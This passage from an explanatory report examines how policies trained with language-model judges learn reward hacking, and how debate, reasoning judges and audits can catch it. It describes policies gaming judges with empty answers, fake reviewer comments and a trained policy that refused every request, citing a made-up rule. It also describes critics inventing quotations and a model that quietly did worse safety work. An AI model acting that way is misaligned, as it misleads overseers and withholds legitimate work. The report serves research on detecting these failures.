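Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved true scores. But a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which many developers rely on, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

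Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. If the small reward model gave the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then choosing high-scoring answers would partly mean choosing answers whose noise happened to raise their scores. With noise that varied as much as the true scores, the true score would still rise, on average half as much as the reward. A fall suggests errors of another kind, such as the exploitable ones in the previous section.

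More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 increases the gain by only about 41%. The paper's theory assumes that someone chose the pairs before seeing any labels, so it doesn't cover methods such as Ye and Benton's, which collect fresh feedback as the policy changes.

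### Empty and formulaic answers

Policies can also exploit language-model judges in cruder ways. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a run in which 94% of the answers became the same stock phrase introducing some reasoning, with no reasoning after it. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The policy settled on these empty answers within about 170 updates.

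A judge may have many such flaws, and a policy won't exploit all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that one can predict the first flaw a policy will exploit from a simple product, which they call exposure:

exposure = answers per update × share of answers with the flaw × share of those answers that the judge accepts

In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. The policy almost never produced the flawed answers on its own, so they first taught it to produce 14 kinds of flawed answers occasionally. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

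In one follow-up test, the judge accepted one kind of flawed answer 61% of the time and a second kind 90% of the time. The policy exploited the first kind, which it had produced at least 3.6 times as often as the second before training. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, the policy then exploited another in all four runs.

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives an accepted answer its largest advantage when the judge rejects every other answer in the group, which often happens on hard problems. A policy would have the same opportunity to exploit the judge on research claims that it usually gets wrong.

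A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would learn to exploit it. Models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the flawed answers, which are too rare in ordinary data to affect its accuracy much.

Developers can retrain a judge to reject the tricks they have found. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search soon found other strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Consulting an accurate checker now and then also helps, though in one experiment the checker had to supply the reward on every second update to prevent a collapse.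 The evidence on what works is limited, because only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during actual training.

### Wrong answers that fool several judges

Wrong answers that look ordinary are harder to notice than empty ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a model that learned to write them. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and then trained on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer. Zhou made it answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

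After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the judge's pass rate was not inflated, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

Rewarding an answer only if several judges all accept it did not stop wrong answers from passing when Zhou tried it with models from three developers. After training against the single judge, the three separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. All three accepted 55%, compared with the 47% expected if their errors had been independent. The errors overlap, but wrong answers passed mostly because each judge had become easy to fool. Training against the panel itself raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three from 41% to 73%, and a larger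 judge that took no part in training also accepted more of them.

Other work on panels is only slightly more encouraging. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes that earlier groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, partly because the members shared errors. It adds that when judges share a doubt, the trained model can learn to refuse to answer, and that using a panel doesn't remove this problem.

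Zhou got the judge to accept far fewer wrong answers by making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only exact matches. With this version as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training.

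This works because the judge could solve 93% of the problems. A judge that accepts only exact matches with its own independent answer can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. On programming problems, the same rule made a weak judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. To apply the rule to a claim that method A outperforms method B, the judge would have to predict the result of the experiment, and an open-ended research plan has no single answer to match. The method prevented the inflation but did not make the policy better at mathematics.

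### Judges that reason before they score

Open-ended questions have no reference answer for a judge to compare against, so developers have tried using judges that reason before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects against reward hacking. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model as the gold-standard judge, whose scores are treated as correct. They had this judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores.

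Some of the small judges learned to output a score directly, while others learned to reason first. The reasoning judges trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores, then went through a round of GRPO that rewarded them for scores close to the gold-standard judge's. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a policy, and the gold-standard judge scored the policy on 1,000 new requests. The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when policies were trained with them.

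| Small judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned only through rewards | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

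Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed it, and a penalty for drift didn't prevent it. Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't explain why reasoning judges did better, because the 4B reasoning judge had one of the lowest agreement figures in the table. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since judges that developed their own reasoning did no better than judges without any. Longer reasoning gave better protection. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring did worse than those that wrote 200, and those that wrote nearly 1,000 did best.

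Liu and colleagues don't establish the cause, but a plausible explanation is that a judge trained only on scores learns which features accompany high scores in ordinary answers, and a policy can then produce those features without the quality. A judge that has learned to reproduce the reasoning behind the scores would apply more of the gold-standard judge's checks, so an answer would have to pass them to get a high reward.

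A policy can earn high scores from a judge with bad answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then shot up, and the researchers found out why when they read the answers. One policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused each request, cited a made-up rule against it, and added text praising the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. The gold-standard judge gave these answers high scores, even after several attempts to warn it about the trick in its instructions.

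The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the Llama policy's answers above those of a baseline model 89.6% of the time. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to the best models' scores. The other two policies scored lower. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

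According to the gold-standard judge's scores, the small reasoning judges kept the policy from over-optimising their scores, but the gold-standard judge could itself be wrong. Its scores improved steadily, and only reading the answers revealed the problem. The same doubt applies to Ye and Benton's experiments with an AI "expert".

### Adding a critic

A weak judge might do better with help from a model as strong as the one it is judging. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a policy on competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

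Their set-up has three roles:

- The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
- The critic reads the solution and argues against it.
- The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct.

A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy learned to act as both solver and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model that could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the policy for most of the training.

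The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate, and the reward was their average. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging reduces only the random part of the judge's errors.

After training, a developer keeps only the solver's first answer. The critic is meant to make the reward more accurate, and nobody needs to read its arguments.

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

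MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has one of about 0. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct at both points in training.

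| Point in training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 690 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The reward has gone up by 0.21, although the policy is no better at mathematics. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 75%, because most answers are correct and the judge now accepts nearly everything. The MCC shows more clearly how much worse the judge has become. It would also fall if the judge became too harsh, which matters when a critic is trying to get solutions rejected.

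### What debate training achieved

With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The policy had started to add comments imitating the judge or another reviewer to its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

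With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The policy still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not imitate the judge. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the distance between the judge alone and the answer key. With the unrounded figures,

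gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the debate runs would have recovered 66% of the gap. The four debate runs also had different word limits or instructions, and the statistics treat several answers to the same problem as independent, which exaggerates their precision. Debate probably raised the peak by about two points.

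How accuracy changes after the peak matters more. The judge-only runs reached 72.6% at their best point, but Kenton and colleagues needed the answer key to find that point. Someone training a model on research claims wouldn't have one. They would see the reward still rising, so they would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model than they had earlier. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak for many steps, so a developer could stop almost anywhere on the plateau and get nearly the best model. This would be a good reason to use debate even if it had not raised the peak.

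Some of the stability in the debate runs could come from slower learning rather than from the critic. Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly takes longer to learn how to fool a judge.

A second experiment is less open to this explanation because it compared two forms of debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The policy trained with the judge alone learned to fool the weakened judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With both, the policy trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the policy trained with the normal judge and a critic. The solver's reply made no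 difference with the normal judge.

They also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since a model with a learned tendency to mislead might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to fool it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster. In early tests, a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

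Reducing the number of training problems to a fifth sped everything up. It hurt the policy trained on the answer key more, because less of that policy's improvement carried over to new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks that fool the judge on one problem tend to work on others, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a few research claims that the judge is easily fooled on could teach a policy a habit that it applies to all research claims.

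### Why the critic needs a word limit

The critic's reward also comes from the judge, so the critic can learn to fool the judge too. In early experiments with no length limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem whether or not the solution was correct, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques longer than a set limit. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. They now think that a critic will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it.

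Even with the limits, many critiques were poor. Some pointed out steps that the solver had in fact skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem or used bold type and capital letters to insist that the solution was wrong. With the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Under one version of the instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only for rejections, and it ended up behaving like a critic instructed to attack.

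In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver's first answer improves. This is reasonable if the judge rejects false criticism more often than true criticism. Otherwise, the solver learns to avoid whatever attracts convincing complaints, which could include correct but unusual methods.

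A limit of 150 words also restricts honest critics. Some serious objections to a research plan fit in one line, such as "The gain could come from the extra training rather than the filter." But showing that a statistical analysis is subtly wrong may take a page, and if the critic has to leave out the explanation, the judge may side with a confidently written solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit could make the judge miss subtle flaws.

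The judge seems to limit training more than the critic's ability does. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well when they rewarded it for giving the right verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or may rarely have changed in response to the critic.

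### Other experiments with debate

A concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a less reassuring result. It also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy improved more than it did without a critic, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of these solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

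The solver improved while its judge got worse. This can happen because even a judge that rejects most correct solutions has a positive J if it rejects wrong ones at a higher rate. That difference could disappear with longer training.

Kenton and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the tasks. The other project's policy could already solve most of its problems, and the researchers had limited the length of its reasoning to make room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. The two sets of results are also more similar than they first appear, because critics at Google DeepMind also fooled the judge until the researchers introduced the word limits. Together, the projects suggest that a trained critic can improve the solver, at least in mathematics, though neither shows that the critic is trustworthy.

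Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate produced better verdicts than hearing only one side if the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar contrast between people and weaker AI judges. A developer who uses a very small judge to save money could therefore lose the benefit of the critic. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used another debate protocol to train models on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they designed the rewards to fit the theory.

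All of these training experiments used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could tell that debate was helping. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge only had to decide whether a final answer was correct, which a sound mathematical argument can settle. They expect judges to find persuasive but unsound arguments much harder to recognise where no objective answer exists. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a more powerful language model's judgments in place of known answers. Liu and colleagues used their gold-standard judge in this way, and it gave high marks to a policy that refused to do its work.

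## Testing a judge before relying on it

A developer can find many of a judge's faults before training starts by changing the judge's input and checking whether its verdict changes. Rewording an answer shouldn't affect the verdict, but adding a serious error should. The table lists seven tests, roughly in order of increasing cost, so that a team can reject a bad judge before paying experts to check its verdicts.

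| Test | What the team does | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Shows each pair of answers in both orders | The judge favours one position |
| Paraphrase | Rewords answers without changing their claims | The judge responds to style |
| Length control | Adds or removes filler | The judge rewards length |
| Later papers | Uses results that became public after the judge's training | The judge remembers outcomes |
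| Unseen fields | Keeps a whole field out of the training data | The judge learned one field's habits |
| Planted errors | Adds an error that undermines a main claim | The judge doesn't follow the argument |
| Policy outputs | Has experts check the policy's answers at several points in training | The policy is learning to fool the judge |

### Changes that should not affect the verdict

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the better answer in both orders for 60 pairs, in one order for 30 and in neither for 10. Its average accuracy is 75%, but its choice changed with the order for 30 pairs, so a team should report the 60% and the 30% separately. Randomising the order during training turns this bias into noise, so that it doesn't favour the same position every time, as it would with a fixed order.

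In the paraphrase test, another model rewords each answer, and a person checks a sample to confirm that the claims haven't changed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of an answer's reasoning. After a policy had trained against this judge, rewording the policy's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the policy had learned was apparently a way of writing. Rule-based checkers can fail this test too. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

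To test a judge for length bias, researchers can have it score the same answers before and after adding a paragraph of true but irrelevant background to each. Comparing its scores for long and short answers is a poor test, because the longer answers may be better. If the judge accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers before the padding and 35 afterwards, a policy can raise its reward by padding.

### Later papers and unseen fields

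A judge may seem to predict a result that was in its base model's training data. The relevant date is when the result first became public, which can be months before the paper is presented at a conference. A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also an imperfect guide, because it usually covers only the first stage of training and the developer may have used newer text later.

Holding out individual papers doesn't show how a judge will do in a new field. For example, the model that Mule and colleagues trained lost its lead over GPT-5 outside its original benchmarks. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. All the judges did somewhat worse on new questions, even of a familiar kind, than on new answers to questions from their training.

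### Planting errors in papers

A planted error gives the team a known fault without waiting for someone to discover one. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a benchmark of 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 ICML conference and first posted online after January 2025. For each paper, they did the following:

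1. A language model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, listed the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined it. The error had to fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.
3. A fresh copy of the same model discarded errors that were invalid or too easy.
4. Another fresh copy searched the altered paper, knowing that it contained an error. The researchers discarded every error that it found.

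Only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's passed this process, which ended by converting the altered source files to PDFs. Xi and colleagues then kept at most one error per paper from each model, so a paper could appear twice in the benchmark. People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 to be valid. Most of the other eight only restated an assumption or limitation the paper already had.

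Each model under test read the PDF and returned up to ten short passages, with the most serious suspected error first. It succeeded if any passage matched the planted error.

| Model | Found with its first passage | Found within ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% |

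The filters had removed the easy errors, so these scores don't measure how many ordinary errors a model would catch. The scores also depend on which model planted the errors. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini planted but only 30.9% of those GPT-5 planted, which another copy of GPT-5 had already looked for and missed. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The benchmark also has no penalty for false alarms. A model that flags ten passages in every paper loses no points, but a judge that did so would reject sound papers too. A team can fix this by giving the judge both the original paper and the altered one. A useful judge accepts the original, rejects the altered one and names the planted error as the reason.

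### Looking for errors that are already there

Original papers usually contain errors, though. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and contradictions between text and results. One copy of GPT-5 listed mistakes and a second tried to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. It found that one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of examples instead of about 0.3 million.

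Bianchi and colleagues checked all 316 mistakes flagged in a random sample of 60 papers that each had at least one potentially serious flag. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Precision doesn't measure how many mistakes the system missed, so they also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The system found 60.0% of these on average over three runs. This is higher than GPT-5's 39.1% on FLAWS, but many of the planted mistakes were simple slips, such as a miscalculation or a wrong citation, while the FLAWS errors had passed filters designed to keep only difficult ones.

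Bianchi and colleagues' system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers. A judge that rejected every paper with a flagged mistake would reject nearly all of them, so it also has to decide which mistakes matter. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the system called 76 potentially serious and the human reviewers called 86 serious, but only 62 were in both groups. Bianchi and colleagues told the system to ignore experimental design, so these results don't show whether it would notice a missing control.

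Real mistakes also complicate tests with planted errors. A model might use several of its ten passages on real mistakes and get no credit for them. In a test of accept-or-reject verdicts, a judge could correctly reject an altered paper for a reason unrelated to the planted error, so the team needs to read the judge's explanation.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough

A judge could pass the first six tests and still be unsafe to train against, because training reinforces answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose one answer in 5,000 contains a phrase that always fools the judge. A test set of 1,000 ordinary answers has an 82% chance of containing no such answer, so the test would probably miss the problem. A training run with 25,600 answers, the size that Lin and colleagues considered, would include about five of them even if training did not make the phrase more common.

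Ordinary test sets also leave out answers that no honest respondent would write. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which researchers gave judges answers consisting only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening to a line of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. A team should add such answers to its tests, although a judge that rejects the known ones may still accept others.

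A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers partly predicts whether training with it will improve a policy. In one experiment in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy can mislead in finer comparisons between judges. A checker that was much more accurate than a standard one on fixed answers improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another experiment, a judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

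The team therefore has to test the judge on answers from the policy itself. It can do some of this before training with best-of-n sampling, by asking experts to check the answer the judge scores highest out of, say, 64 for each prompt. It also needs to run checks during training. In experiments where researchers deliberately gave judges biases, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after anywhere from 68 to 478 updates and never exploited the other two, so a single check after 50 updates would have found nothing.

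### How judges age

A judge's accuracy can also fall simply because the answers get better. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate was therefore 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) for that model would have been 0.17.

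The comparison is fairly clean because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model got wrong at least once. Weak models made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The same pattern appeared with nearly all the judges and in all three subjects tested.

A more capable judge didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter out wrong answers from strong models, GPT-4o helped hardly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. Judges made the opposite error on difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest, many of them because the judge had solved the problem itself and got it wrong.

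The drop from 68% to 17% is between two models, neither of which was trained against the judge. But a policy that improves during training may move in the same direction, giving fewer wrong answers, each harder to recognise. In a medical experiment in the survey, as a policy trained against a weak judge that used rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge got wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

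Singh and colleagues tested whether retraining a judge helps. They trained judges on answers to competition mathematics problems from four weaker, mostly older models, then tested them on answers from five stronger models. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model was better. A pair counted only if the judge chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders. All nine judges (three base models, each trained in three ways) scored lower on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

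Some of that loss could be because stronger models' answers are harder to judge. Outdated training data also contributed, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them. On the older models' answers, these newer judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the older judges. A developer can therefore retrain a judge on recent answers and lose little performance on old ones.

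### Models that prefer their own work

Using a newer model keeps the judge up to date, but it may still favour its own work. Singh and colleagues list this among the known biases of language-model judges, along with position and length biases. This bias does the most harm when the judge's own work is poor, which can be true even of leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

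Such a judge might overrate a research claim like one from an earlier round of these tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' word budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If GPT-6 Astra also judged the write-up, it might well repeat the mistake and accept the finding.

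Many developers use the same model, or a copy of it, as both policy and judge, which may bias the judge toward its own outputs. To test for this bias, a team can collect pairs in which experts prefer a person's work to the model's, hide who wrote what, and count how often the judge picks the model's. Running another developer's judge on the same pairs helps show whether the first judge favors its own outputs or model-written text in general.

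### An audit of 200 verdicts

Suppose a team wants to know how often its judge accepts wrong answers from the current policy. It draws 200 research questions at random, takes one answer to each and records the judge's verdicts. Experts then decide which answers are correct without seeing the verdicts. These are invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
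| Wrong answers | 18 | 102 | 120 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 174 of the 200 answers, or 87%. Its false-positive rate is 15% (18 of 120) and its false-negative rate is 10% (8 of 80), so J is 0.75. Of the 90 answers it accepts, 20% are wrong.

The estimate of 15% rests on only 120 answers. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

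In this formula, p is the measured rate, n is the number of wrong answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 120, the interval runs from 9.7% to 22.5%. The same formula gives 5.2% to 18.5% for the false-negative rate, and combining the two gives a J between about 0.64 and 0.82. Even if the judge had accepted none of the 120 wrong answers, the upper limit for its false-positive rate would be 3.1%.

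An audit of this size can miss a real change. If an earlier audit had found that the judge accepted 10 of 125 wrong answers, or 8%, the rate would seem to have nearly doubled. But the 95% interval for the increase would run from about −1 to +15 points, so the team couldn't rule out chance. The team would need about four times as many answers to halve the width of an interval.

It also matters that the test uses only one answer per question, because a judge's errors on answers to the same question can be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 200 verdicts on 25 questions with eight answers each would provide about as much information as 42 independent verdicts (200 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

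The team should also read the 18 wrong answers that the judge accepted. Suppose 20 of the 120 wrong answers mention a "robustness check" without giving its results, and the judge accepted 14 of those 20 (70%) but only 4 of the other 100. If the policy learned to mention such a check in every answer, the false-positive rate could rise from 15% to about 70%, and J could fall to 0.20. The team noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it should test the pattern by adding and removing the phrase in fresh answers.

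The experts may not be able to settle every research claim. Suppose they were unsure about 10 of the 72 accepted answers they had marked as correct. If all 10 were wrong, the false-positive rate would be 28/130, or 21.5%. The Wilson interval doesn't account for this uncertainty. The team should leave such answers unlabelled and report the rate both ways, assuming they are all correct and assuming they are all wrong.

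A useful report of the audit would include:

- all four counts in the table, both error rates and J, with their intervals;
- the exact judge model, its instructions and the share of its verdicts that were unusable;
- how the team drew the questions, and which stage of training the answers came from;
- who the experts were, how often they disagreed and how many answers they couldn't settle;
- any feature shared by the false positives, and the results of testing it on fresh answers.

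Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend identifying the model that grades the final policy separately from the training judge.

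## Supervision when nobody can check the answer

The audit of 200 verdicts depends on experts who can tell which answers are correct. If the experts share the judge's mistakes, the judge will score well on the audit. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that shared mistakes could defeat a leading plan for making advanced AI safe, in which AI agents do more and more of the safety research.

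Under this plan, people and AI agents study the next, more capable agent before anyone deploys it. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal). If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research. Real agents may not meet this condition: in November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. But even with honest agents, Bowkis and colleagues argue, an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong, for four reasons:

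1. It relies on some judgments that people systematically get wrong.
2. Training agents to win approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
3. Even if every result is sound, people or agents can combine the results wrongly, because the results share assumptions.
4. A developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

### Judgments that people get wrong

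Developers can't safely put an untested AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They have to use indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from a good score about the system's behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues think people are bad at this kind of judgment. Their main evidence is the history of science, including physicists' belief in the aether.

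The aether example shows that a whole field can be wrong, but one well-chosen case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and physicists did eventually find the error. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself, more reliably in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that alignment researchers can't wait for such a correction.

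*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, also emphasises that alignment research may lack tasks where researchers can safely learn from the outcome. By contrast, someone trying to make a model more capable can train it, measure the result and try again.

Most research claims are not like this. If a judge wrongly accepts the claim that method A outperforms method B, people may waste money on A until somebody repeats the comparison. The argument is strongest for claims that people must act on before they can test them. For ordinary claims about machine learning, the main obstacles to checking are cost and delay.

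### Errors that reviewers miss

Suppose an agent's research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training on the reviewers' verdicts then removes most of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones.

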